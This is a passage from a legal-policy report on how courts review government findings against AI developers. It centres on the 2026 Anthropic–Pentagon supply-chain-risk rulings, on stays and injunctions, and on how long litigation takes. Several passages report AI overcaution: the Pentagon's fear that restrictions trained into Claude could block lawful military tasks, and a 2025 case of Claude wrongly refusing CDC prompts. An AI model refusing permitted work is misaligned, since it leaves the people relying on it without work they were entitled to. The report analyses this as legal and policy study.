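The agency should keep the log of every run, including pilot and discarded runs, and record the model's exact version and settings. Some of this information may exist only on the developer's servers. For example, ARC Prize could not see the reasoning that OpenAI's system carried over between moves. The agency therefore needs a legal right to such data, and the developer should have to preserve the version tested, because neither side can repeat the test without both.

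An agency that hires an outside evaluator should check who controls the results. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under an agreement that gave OpenAI a legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR says it did not change any conclusions in response to OpenAI's review, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

The decision should also report how the score changes under the main alternatives, such as counting cheating as failure or removing the disputed tasks. If the model stays above the threshold each time, a mistake about one choice may be harmless. The trucking agency tried something similar by assuming a higher risk in the eleventh hour of driving, but it never claimed the higher figure was high enough to account for both steps its critics disputed.

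The developer should first repeat the agency's test exactly, if it can get the details, and only then change the prompts or tools. In the running example it changed both at once, so its 84 successes show only that a different test gives a different score. If it had recorded 84 successes with the agency's own setup, the agency would have to explain why nobody could reproduce its result, and a judge would find it much harder to dismiss the dispute as a disagreement between experts.

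## The two Anthropic judgments of August and September 2026

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the closest thing to a test case so far. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude without restrictions. The dispute led to two judgments within a month, one in favor of each side, and neither concerned a capability threshold.

### The quarrel over two restrictions

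American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

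That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. He said he was describing how the company's models fail, not second-guessing military operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

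The Pentagon held that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, makes the same case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty commanders face when a supplier of essential AI reserves control over lawful military uses.

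On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth published the post on X that led to the formal designation of 3 March.

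### One label, two statutes

Hegseth used two laws that define "supply chain risk" differently. Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code dates from a 2010 effort in Congress to protect military computer systems from tampering. Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
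| What they may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Target | National security systems | Covered information-technology products |
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Won | Lost |

The 2018 act lets an excluded company petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of notice, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. The older law does not provide for such a petition, so Anthropic sued under the APA in San Francisco, where it could also challenge the President's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. It filed both cases on 9 March. Because the two designations had separate legal bases, Anthropic could win one case and still be unable to sell to the Pentagon.

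### Judge Lin's judgment

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The government's entire rationale for the designation was a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, the first working day after Hegseth's post. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could contain backdoors. He also complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

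The government's technical claims failed. Anthropic's executives stated in declarations that a deployed model cannot change by itself and that the company cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. They added that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before using it. The government did not dispute this. On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from updates. By the summer the government was arguing that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin replied that many defence software suppliers could do the same, and that Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and argued with the Pentagon in public.

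She also held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. Michael had argued that Anthropic's contract terms gave it a veto over operations and so made it a supply-chain risk. Lin read "adversary" and the verbs that follow it as referring to covert acts and hacks, not to a supplier that openly insists on its terms. The government argued that predicting such risks was within the Pentagon's special expertise, so her review had to be "most deferential", as in *Baltimore Gas*. Lin held that the designation failed even under maximum deference, because nobody had given a reason to suspect Anthropic of planning sabotage.

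The statute also required Hegseth to determine in writing that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and to tell congressional committees which ones he had considered. He signed a statement to that effect and sent the committees six identical letters, but did not discuss any alternative in them or in the statement. An obvious alternative was to remove Claude through ordinary procurement procedures, with the help Amodei had offered. Pentagon regulations also called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who held a different post, said a reorganisation had given his office that job, but he did not say that anyone had amended the regulations.

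Lin found the designation arbitrary for these reasons and because the stated justification looked like a pretext. A cabinet secretary may prefer a result before staff have studied the question, but the Pentagon designated Anthropic two working days after Hegseth's post. In the Supreme Court case that the government cited, the agency had spent six weeks reconsidering its decision. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin admitted the email as evidence of bad faith, although it was outside the administrative record, and said she would have reached the same conclusion without it.

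The judge followed *Hesai* on due process. Anthropic had lost the right to compete for government work and the government had labelled it an adversary, so it was entitled to notice and a chance to reply unless the matter was urgent, and she found that it was not. With notice, Anthropic could easily have corrected the Pentagon's mistake about remote access. Secrecy did not justify withholding notice either, because the government had filed its whole record publicly.

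For its First Amendment claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way even without the speech. It had a respectable argument, because Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and the Pentagon acted only when the company refused its terms.

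Lin was not persuaded, because the same restrictions had been in force for two years and nobody had called them a security risk until the press reported the dispute. The government had also said in court that its fear of tampering did not depend on its contractual rights. If so, Anthropic would not have removed the supposed danger by accepting the government's terms. Hegseth's post had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo had cited its public statements as a reason for distrust.

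The government asked Lin to leave the designation in force while the Pentagon reconsidered it, as the D.C. Circuit had done in *Hesai*. She refused because the errors in *Hesai* were only procedural. She vacated the designation and granted a permanent injunction, but the Pentagon can still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic and choose another supplier. Anthropic lost its claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. It also lost one of its APA claims against five agencies, including NASA, because it had not shown that their steps to drop Claude were final.

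### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by 2 to 1, in an opinion written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao. At the hearing in May both judges had stressed how unpredictable AI is, and Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

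Anthropic argued that "manipulate" must involve a bad motive because it comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". The majority disagreed, and the National Law Review explains that it considered training Claude not to perform certain tasks to be manipulation of its design in the plain sense. The definition uses "manipulate" twice, and the word does not always imply bad intent. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority as saying it had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions". Under section 4713, however, the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

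The wording gives this reading some support. In the 2018 act, Congress wrote "any person" instead of "adversary" and attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs. A supplier can also "extract data" for innocent reasons.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She applied a standard rule for lists that end in a general phrase, under which the earlier items limit its meaning. "Or otherwise manipulate" would then cover only deliberately subversive or deceptive acts. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not reach "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that the government could otherwise designate any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked. (The summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of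 War* reverses her position.)

Her reading also has support in the text. If any deliberate change to a product's design counts as manipulation, Congress had little reason to specify that someone must introduce an unwanted function "maliciously". The majority's reading also covers much ordinary business. The National Law Review suggests that it could apply to a software company that sends out updates or can cut off customers who don't pay.

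Because the majority required no bad motive, the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic might become a saboteur. It could rely on the company's own statement that it trained restrictions into Claude. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might use such restrictions to block military tasks that the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. It worried that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could make operations fail, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

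In San Francisco the government had also cited a real example of unwanted refusals, from 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin gave this little weight because Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem and nothing suggested malice. Under the D.C. Circuit's definition, the absence of malice would not have mattered.

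Like section 3252, the 2018 act required the Pentagon to find that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. The majority accepted that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over the delay and expense of reviewing each system that used Claude. Anthropic objected that the designation branded it a security threat, which an ordinary contract termination would not have done. The judges doubted that the designation had caused much harm, because the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion. They added that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have been just as damaging.

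The constitutional claims also failed. The majority held that Anthropic could have its hearing after the designation because the government had a legitimate need to act quickly. Anthropic had argued that the Pentagon undermined its own case by requiring the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. But the Pentagon could reasonably need months to remove Claude from its own systems and still want contractors to stop relying on it immediately. The Pentagon did consider a request for reconsideration and had decided it by early June.

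On the First Amendment, the majority found that the contract dispute, rather than Anthropic's public statements, had caused the designation. The Pentagon had tolerated years of advocacy and kept seeking a deal after Anthropic published articles calling for limits on AI.

### Why the two courts disagreed

The difference between the statutes explains much of the difference between the judgments. A company can openly restrict its product without being an adversary, so Anthropic could fall outside the older definition and inside the newer one. The D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion about section 3252.

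The remaining differences between the judgments arose partly because Lin was reviewing more of the government's conduct. She also had to consider the President's ban, which covered agencies with no national security role, and Hegseth's order to contractors, which the government no longer defended. These measures looked more like punishment than an order limited to the Pentagon's own work did. For the constitutional claims, Lin could also use evidence from outside the administrative record. Legal wording cannot explain these differences, because both statutes required the Pentagon to rule out less intrusive measures and both courts applied the same Constitution.

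But the judges also drew opposite conclusions from similar facts. Lin took the continuing negotiations as a sign that officials did not really fear sabotage, while the majority in Washington thought the Pentagon's continued interest in a deal suggested that it was not retaliating. The majority doubted that the designation had hurt Anthropic's reputation, citing the company's rising value. Lin gave little weight to similar evidence of revenue growth because the growth came after she had blocked the older designation in March.

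These differences seem to come mainly from how far each court trusted the government on national security. Lin quoted the Supreme Court's warning that such concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role". The D.C. Circuit concluded that balancing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility.

Lin's approach is more convincing on less intrusive measures, because a requirement to consider alternatives has little effect if an official can meet it by signing a standard sentence. The majority is more convincing on the harm from unexpected refusals. Commanders cannot easily test a model on every order they might give. Lin notes that Anthropic had no remote access, but restrictions trained into Claude could still block a lawful task.

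### What would carry over to a capability finding

The main difference from a capability case is the government's role. The Pentagon was choosing a supplier, and the government has always had wide freedom to choose whom it buys from. An agency that halts a training run restricts what a company does with its own property, so it could not simply cite the D.C. Circuit's respect for a "clean break", especially if the model had no military use.

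The rulings on "subvert" and "manipulate" would not carry over either, but they show how much statutory wording matters. The D.C. Circuit upheld a prediction about what Anthropic might do because section 4713 covers a "risk" that someone "may" interfere with a product. The statute in the running example depends on what a model "can complete", so a reasonable fear would not be enough. If Congress instead let an agency act on a "risk that a model may" do such work, a court might uphold a finding based on much weaker tests.

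Lin's reasoning about the memo would apply more directly. Suppose the head of the AI agency announces on a Friday that a model has crossed the threshold, and the testers write up the 112 successes on Monday. The developer could argue that the agency reached its conclusion before it looked at the evidence. The agency could largely rebut that argument with dated logs from before the announcement. By contrast, the Pentagon's only analysis from before Hegseth's post was a contractor's preliminary report dated the previous day, and Lin found no evidence in it of the risks Hegseth cited.

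The mistake about remote access also shows why notice matters. A developer can tell an agency that the agency's testers used the wrong version of a model or misunderstood a tool, and the agency can check this in a day. If the developer first sees the analysis in court, as Anthropic did, the agency may already be committed to its error. The D.C. Circuit's ruling would help the agency only if it could show a similar need to act quickly, for example because a large training run was about to begin.

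Real test results will probably make retaliation claims harder to win. An agency could point to 112 successes in 200 runs as a reason it would have acted even if the developer had never criticised it. A developer would have a better case if a rival with similar scores had kept quiet and received no finding. Under Lin's approach, insults in an official announcement would help to prove a retaliatory motive. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a developer suing in Washington would need stronger evidence that its public criticism, rather than the underlying dispute, had caused the finding.

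Where a developer sues may therefore matter a great deal, because trial judges in Washington must follow the D.C. Circuit. The FRONTIER Act bill would send every challenge there, so a developer with a claim like Anthropic's could not sue in San Francisco.

The two kinds of law could also place conflicting demands on developers. A regulator worried about a dangerous capability would normally want the developer to train its model to refuse harmful requests. The D.C. Circuit has held that such restrictions can support a supply-chain designation if the Pentagon considers them an obstacle to its work. A developer could offer the Pentagon a separate version with fewer refusals. Anthropic did so, but that did not settle the dispute over the last two restrictions.

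### Where the cases stand

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the court had not announced a decision by mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The court normally withholds its mandate, the formal order that puts a ruling into effect, until it has dealt with such a request. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) also reports that the panel delayed its decision. The delay does little to help Anthropic, because the court refused in April to suspend the designation, which remains in force.

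The government had appealed Lin's March preliminary injunction in the California case to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. A later National Law Review article reported no further action in the California case after the permanent injunction, and by October there was no reliable report of an appeal against the August judgment itself. The government normally has 60 days to appeal a final judgment.

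For now, contractors must keep Anthropic's products out of the Pentagon work that the 2018 act covers, even though Lin has struck down the other designation. If the government appealed and the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin on retaliation, two appeals courts would disagree about whether the Pentagon punished Anthropic for its speech, which would give the Supreme Court a stronger reason to take the case.

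## Stays, injunctions and the length of review, 2021 to 2026

Anthropic waited 200 days for the D.C. Circuit to rule on its designation, which stayed in force throughout. A developer contesting a capability finding could be bound by it for a similar period unless a judge suspended it first. That interim decision may matter more than the final judgment, because the disputed training run could be finished, or no longer worth doing, by the time the court rules.

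### The test for interim relief

The test for a preliminary injunction comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). Environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's sonar training off southern California because sonar can injure whales. The Supreme Court held that anyone seeking a preliminary injunction must show that they are likely to win the case and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardship favours them, and that the injunction is in the public interest. The Navy won because its need for realistic training outweighed the possible harm to the whales.

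Courts decide whether to grant a stay using nearly the same four factors as for a preliminary injunction. The Supreme Court set them out in *Nken v. Holder* (2009), in which a man from Cameroon asked to remain in the United States while a court reviewed his deportation order. When the government is the opposing party, the last two factors, harm to that party and the public interest, merge because the government's interest is also the public's.

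Harm is irreparable if winning the case later cannot undo it. Lost revenue can qualify in these cases if it is large enough, because the federal government is usually immune from damages.

How strong the developer's case must be depends partly on where it sues. In the Ninth Circuit, "serious questions" about the government's position can be enough if the hardship falls much more heavily on the developer. The D.C. Circuit has not settled whether courts may still use that sliding scale after *Winter*.

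Section 705 of the APA lets a court postpone the effective date of an agency's action, or preserve the parties' rights, until review is over. Courts apply the same four factors as for a preliminary injunction. The section suits capability findings well because a judge can attach conditions and suspend only as much of the decision as necessary. An agency can also postpone its own decision, and a developer that petitions a court of appeals must ordinarily ask the agency for a postponement before asking the court.

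*Trump v. CASA* (2025) limited how many people an injunction can protect. District judges had blocked the President's birthright citizenship order nationwide. The Supreme Court held, 6 to 3, that universal injunctions probably exceed the power Congress gave the courts, and that an injunction should be no broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. This makes little difference to a finding about one developer's model, because the developer is the plaintiff. It matters more for a general rule on testing, because if one company won an injunction against the rule, its competitors might still have to obey it. The Court did not decide whether the APA lets judges cancel a rule for everyone, so companies challenging a rule will probably ask for a section 705 stay as well as an injunction.

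### Four rulings

Courts have applied the four factors to a designated technology company in at least four recent rulings.

| | Xiaomi, March 2021 | Anthropic in California, March 2026 | Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, April 2026 | WuXi AppTec, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | Highly likely | Likely | Not decided | Likely |
| Irreparable harm | Reputation, investors and customers | Constitutional rights, reputation and sales | Some, mainly financial | Customers unlikely to return |
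| Government and public interest | Security interest not compelling | Pentagon free to drop Claude anyway | Military's choice of supplier during a conflict | An accurate list |
| Result | Injunction | Injunction | Stay refused, case expedited | Injunction |

The Pentagon designated the phone maker Xiaomi a "Communist Chinese Military Company" on 14 January 2021. It cited Xiaomi's investment in 5G and AI and an award its founder had received from the Chinese state. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2021) noted that more than 500 entrepreneurs had received the same award, including a maker of chili sauce. Xiaomi had already lost about $10 billion in market value, and the designation would largely cut it off from American capital markets, where it had raised a third of its financing in 2020. The government's lawyer conceded that he could not identify any technology that Xiaomi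 had passed to the Chinese state. The judge granted Xiaomi an injunction three days before the main restrictions were due to begin.

The Pentagon soon stopped defending its designation of Xiaomi. Lawyers filed a proposed final order in *Xiaomi Corporation v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2021) on 20 May, and Xiaomi announced on 26 May that the court had removed the designation.

In June 2026, the Pentagon added WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that develops and manufactures drugs for other firms, to the successor list and published a one-sentence justification. In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the unpublished report behind the decision was based on a misreading of its sources. The Pentagon thought that a state-linked fund owned 5.32% of WuXi, but that figure was the share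 of the fund's portfolio invested in the company. The fund's actual stake was closer to 0.001%, according to The National Law Review's *BIOSECURE Act Update*.

The government argued that WuXi's early losses were trivial compared with its annual revenue of $6.7 billion. Boasberg replied that a company need not lose any particular percentage of its revenue, and that these losses were still growing. They would also be hard to reverse. A customer that moves a drug to another manufacturer may have to validate the process again and make new filings with the FDA, so it is unlikely to move back even if WuXi later wins.

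### Why Anthropic won one and lost the other

Anthropic asked two courts for relief in the same dispute in the same month. In the Northern District of California, Judge Lin found that the government's measures likely violated the company's constitutional rights, which by itself counted as irreparable harm. Anthropic also showed that three deals worth over $180 million had collapsed when close to signing. Its chief financial officer estimated that the company could lose between hundreds of millions and several billion dollars in revenue that year.

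The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but called its interests "primarily financial" because the company had not shown that it had stopped speaking out. Lin had held that Anthropic did not need to show this. The appeals judges also quoted a public statement by Amodei that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of customers. Developers in disputes with the government will often face this difficulty, because they have to reassure customers while trying to convince a judge that they are being seriously harmed.

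The two courts also disagreed about the harm to the government. Lin's injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, so she saw no harm to military operations. The D.C. Circuit thought a stay would force the military to keep dealing with an unwanted supplier during an active conflict. That overstates the effect on the Pentagon's own contracts, which it could have ended by ordinary means. The concern is stronger for the many contractors whose military work might have relied on Claude, because the designation was a quick way to remove it from that work.

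The D.C. Circuit reached this result without assessing who was likely to win, saying that the case raised "novel and difficult questions" on which precedent shed little light. That helped the government. All three judges who granted injunctions first found the government's action probably unlawful, then quoted a maxim that the government "cannot suffer harm from an injunction that merely ends an unlawful practice". A court that has not considered the merits cannot use that maxim to discount the government's stated security interest.

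The maxim would be much less persuasive in a dispute over a dangerous model, because an agency can explain a finding badly and still be right about the model, and suspending a correct finding could do serious harm. Boasberg made a similar distinction when he noted that he had found errors in the Pentagon's reasoning, not that WuXi posed no conceivable risk. He could grant relief more easily because nobody had suggested that classified evidence might fill the gaps in that reasoning. An AI agency could argue that its secret test results fill such gaps.

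### A stay for a training run

Suppose the developer in the running example sues the day after the finding, its next training run would take four months, and the court takes 200 days to decide the case. If the court grants a stay, the developer will finish the run before judgment. If the court refuses, the developer will lose more than six months even if it wins. The interim ruling may therefore settle most of the practical dispute.

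The developer has a fair argument on the merits if the agency ignored its complaint about the scoring of eight tasks. To show irreparable harm, the developer could point to idle hardware, departing researchers and a lost lead, for which it could not recover damages. The government would answer that the developer can still sell its existing model. It could also distinguish *WuXi*, because an AI customer can often switch back to an earlier supplier in days. But the developer's lead may be harder to recover than its customers if competitors use the time to build better models.

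The harm to the government from a stay is also irreversible. A court can order a developer to delete a model it should not have trained, but it cannot recall a stolen copy or make researchers forget what they learned. A stay might also leave the court with little to decide, because a finding that only forbids a training run has no further effect once the run is finished.

Judge Richard Posner offered a way to compare the two errors in a 1986 case about hospital supplies. A court should grant an injunction if

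P × H₁ > (1 − P) × H₂,

where P is the probability that the plaintiff will win, H₁ is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the court refuses the injunction, and H₂ is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the court grants it. Few judges calculate this, and *Winter* does not require them to, but the formula makes the problem clearer.

Suppose the developer has a 60% chance of winning and would lose $2 billion over 200 days without a stay. The expected cost of wrongly refusing a stay is then 0.6 × $2 billion, or $1.2 billion. The expected cost of wrongly granting one is 0.4 times the expected harm from letting a dangerous run proceed, so a stay is the worse choice if that harm is above $3 billion. A 3% chance of a $100 billion disaster or a 0.3% chance of a $1 trillion disaster would reach that level.

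The government could therefore win almost every time by describing a large enough disaster. To prevent that, a judge should require evidence that this particular run would make the disaster more likely, such as test results showing that the current model is already close to a dangerous capability. The Xiaomi ruling shows that courts can be sceptical of a security interest that officials merely assert.

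The same arithmetic also supports faster review. If the developer's losses were proportional to the delay, a decision within 60 days would reduce H₁ from $2 billion to $600 million, making it much easier to justify refusing a stay. The D.C. Circuit took roughly this approach with Anthropic, refusing the stay but scheduling oral argument for six weeks later.

A judge could also attach conditions to a stay, as section 705 allows. The judge might let the developer train with up to a fixed amount of computing power, provided it keeps the new model on isolated servers and lets the agency test it before continuing. This would preserve part of the lead without allowing the whole run. It would work poorly if the model could already be dangerous inside the company, or if the developer and the agency disagreed about every intermediate test. Judges have little experience supervising such an arrangement.

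The halt should normally remain in place while the judge reads the papers. A few days' delay does the developer relatively little harm. Courts already make short orders of this kind. Judge Lin, for example, delayed her injunction for seven days, without objection from Anthropic, so that the government could ask an appeals court to stop it.

### How long the cases took

Most of the disputes that offer guidance for AI took months, and two took about two years. The last column shows how many times the length of tasks AI can complete would double during each case, assuming a doubling every four months.

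| Case | Interim relief | Time to final judgment | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | Granted after 57 days* | About 4 months* | 1.1 |
| Anthropic in California | Granted after 17 days | 171 days | 1.4 |
| Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit | Refused after 30 days | 200 days | 1.6 |
| ByteDance | Refused after about 3 months | About 8 months | 2 |
| TikTok | None | About 8 months, in two courts | 2 |
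| WuXi AppTec | Granted after 57 days | None reported by mid-November 2026 | – |
| DJI | None | About 22 months, in two courts | 5.5 |
| Hesai | None | About 27 months, in two courts | 6.8 |

*Counted from the designation. The other figures run from the filing of the case.

These are a few prominent disputes, not a representative sample of agency litigation, and the times end at different stages. Anthropic's California case had reached only a trial court judgment after 171 days. DJI's and Hesai's cases had each gone through a trial court and an appeals court, and DJI's then went back to the trial judge. ByteDance's appeal was still pending more than two years after its first judgment.

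Expediting a case does not shorten every stage. In Anthropic's petition, the D.C. Circuit heard argument 71 days after filing and issued its judgment 129 days later. Between argument and judgment, the court asked for more briefs, the Pentagon ruled on Anthropic's request for reconsideration, and the court joined a second petition to the first. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists the last brief on 3 August, almost five months after the case began.

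### What can change in 200 days

The four-month doubling time is contested. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute gave estimates close to it in 2026, but the doubling time since 2019 is nearer seven months, and METR's current tests are unreliable for the longest tasks. If the doubling time is four months, models could complete tasks about three times as long at the end of a 200-day case as at the start, and about 45 times as long after 22 months. If it is seven months, the tasks would be roughly twice as long after 200 days and nine times as long after 22 months.

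Even the slower rate would leave much of the evidence out of date. By the end of a case like DJI's, a court would be reviewing a test of a model that few people still used. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that a leading model keeps its lead for a median of about seven weeks, roughly a quarter of 200 days.

A late judgment can still be useful. A court's reading of "material human assistance" could matter for every later model, and a ruling on notice would bind the agency next time. Delay mostly reduces the value of deciding whether a particular score was correct. If the agency wrongly finds that a model has crossed a threshold, progress is fast enough that the developer's next model may well cross it anyway, so the mistake imposes the duties early. A mistaken finding that a model has not crossed the threshold may matter more as time passes, because the developer could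 build a stronger system without the safeguards that the law required.

### When the model is obsolete

A federal court cannot decide a case that has become moot, meaning that a ruling would no longer affect anyone's rights. If the developer retires the tested model, the government may argue that the case is moot. In the running example, that argument should fail as long as the finding prevents the next training run. It would be stronger if the finding only restricted sales of a model that nobody buys anymore.

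The developer could then rely on an exception for disputes that are capable of repetition but evade review. It would have to show that the government's action ends too quickly for a court to decide its legality, and that the developer can reasonably expect to face the same action again. In *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), a dispute over government contracts, the Supreme Court treated two years as too short for full review. Most AI findings would easily meet the first requirement.

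It is harder to show that the same dispute will recur. A developer that trains a new model every few months can expect another finding, but the agency will use new tasks and get different scores. The Court has not required every fact to be the same. An argument about the meaning of "assistance" would probably survive, but one that the testers wrongly scored task 14 probably would not. Developers should therefore base at least part of their challenge on a method or legal reading that the agency will use again.

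If the agency withdraws its finding, the developer can cite *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) to argue that its lawsuit is not moot. The government had taken a man off the No Fly List and declared that it would not relist him based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously held that his case could continue, because the declaration did not rule out relisting him for the same reasons. An agency that cleared a model and promised not to restore the finding "based on currently available information" would face the same objection.

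### Winning without getting the finding cancelled

Even if a developer wins, the halt may stay in place, because the court can send the finding back to the agency without cancelling it (remand without vacatur). In deciding whether to do so, the D.C. Circuit usually applies the test from *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993) and considers how serious the agency's errors were and how much disruption cancelling the decision would cause. Judges are more willing to leave a decision in force if they think the agency can justify it with a better explanation.

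Leaving a flawed finding in place while the agency reconsiders it makes some sense for a dangerous capability. If the agency forgot to explain its treatment of eight tasks, cancelling the finding might let the developer complete a training run before the agency could add the explanation. But the agency has little reason to hurry while its finding remains in force. When the D.C. Circuit ruled for the People's Mojahedin in 2010, it left the group's terrorist designation in place while the State Department reconsidered. Almost two years later, the department had not decided. In June 2012 the court gave the Secretary of State four months to act and said it would otherwise cancel the designation itself. She removed the group from the list that September, 26 months after the 2010 ruling.

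A delay of that length would make a developer's victory meaningless. A court that leaves a finding in force should therefore order that it lapse after a set period, perhaps 30 days, unless the agency has corrected it. That should be enough time for the agency to answer a comment it ignored. If the court has rejected the test itself, the agency may need several months to run a new one, and the argument for keeping the old finding in force during that time is much weaker.

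Cancelling a finding does not prevent a new one. EconoTimes' *Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec After Court Injunction* (2026) reported that the Pentagon removed WuXi from its list in November 2026, three months after the injunction. The official notice said the removal was "without prejudice to relisting", according to Zhang's *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Boasberg had already said that the Pentagon could designate the company again if it described its evidence accurately. Officials could also restrict WuXi under a part of a 2025 biotechnology law that does not depend on the Pentagon's list.

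Hesai fared worse because the Pentagon relisted it on new grounds five months into its lawsuit. If an AI agency made a new finding every few months, a developer could spend years contesting successive findings without a judgment on any of them. Agencies will sometimes have good reason to issue new findings, since the models do change. The D.C. Circuit's handling of Anthropic's second petition offers a partial solution, because a court that adds the new decision to the existing case does not have to start again. An AI statute could require this whenever the agency applies the same test to a later version of the same model.

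### Ways to shorten the wait

Congress could send challenges straight to a court of appeals, which would let developers skip the trial court, where DJI spent about half of its 22 months. TikTok's case began in the D.C. Circuit, and the Supreme Court decided it about a month after TikTok asked it to intervene. The main drawback is that appeals courts do not hear witnesses. A developer with evidence of bad faith from outside the administrative record, like the email that Lin admitted into evidence, might be unable to use it. Direct review is therefore better for ordinary disputes about testing than for claims that officials were retaliating.

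Congress could also set a deadline for the court, but it would have to decide what happens if the judges miss it. If the finding lapsed, a slow court could let a dangerous training run proceed without anyone deciding that it was safe. If the finding stayed in force, the deadline would barely bind the court. A short deadline would also give judges less time to understand the tests, although they could save some time by telling the parties which questions to address. The D.C. Circuit did this when it expedited Anthropic's case, listing three questions, including whether the company could affect its models after delivery.

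A finding could expire unless the agency renewed it. The FRONTIER Act bill takes this approach, with final orders that last 90 days. A mistaken order would then do limited damage, and the agency would have to test again before renewing it. But the order would expire long before the end of a 200-day case. A small agency might also miss a renewal because its testers were busy, and a developer could block renewal by withholding access to its model until the deadline passed. The law should extend the order for as long as the developer obstructs the test.

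Some statutes automatically suspend a decision when someone challenges it. Automatically suspending an order to halt training would remove most of the law's force, because every developer would sue and many could finish their runs before judgment. An automatic stay is much safer for a fine or a duty to publish, since the government can collect the money or obtain the document later.

A ban on stays creates the opposite risk. A small developer could fail during a 200-day case because an agency had tested the wrong model, and a judge who quickly saw the mistake could not suspend the agency's decision. Congress could probably impose such a ban for AI. In *Yakus*, the case about wartime beef prices, the Supreme Court also accepted a law that stopped courts from suspending price limits before final judgment. The government suggested in Anthropic's case that the 2018 act already bars stays, but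 the D.C. Circuit did not need to decide the question.

A better rule for training halts would let the finding take effect at once but require the agency to defend it before a judge within about two weeks. The judge could then keep the halt, lift it, or allow limited training under conditions. A wrongly halted developer with a simple objection would lose two weeks instead of 200 days. A judge with so little time might misunderstand a difficult test, so the law should also let either side return to court as soon as it has new results from the same model.

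## Specialist tribunals or ordinary courts

A judge who had two weeks to rule on a halted training run would have to learn how AI tests work while deciding the case. Congress could instead assign such cases to people who already understand the tests. Americans have debated that idea since the 1960s. Some existing bodies seat technical experts beside lawyers, but none reviews findings about AI capabilities.

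### The science court

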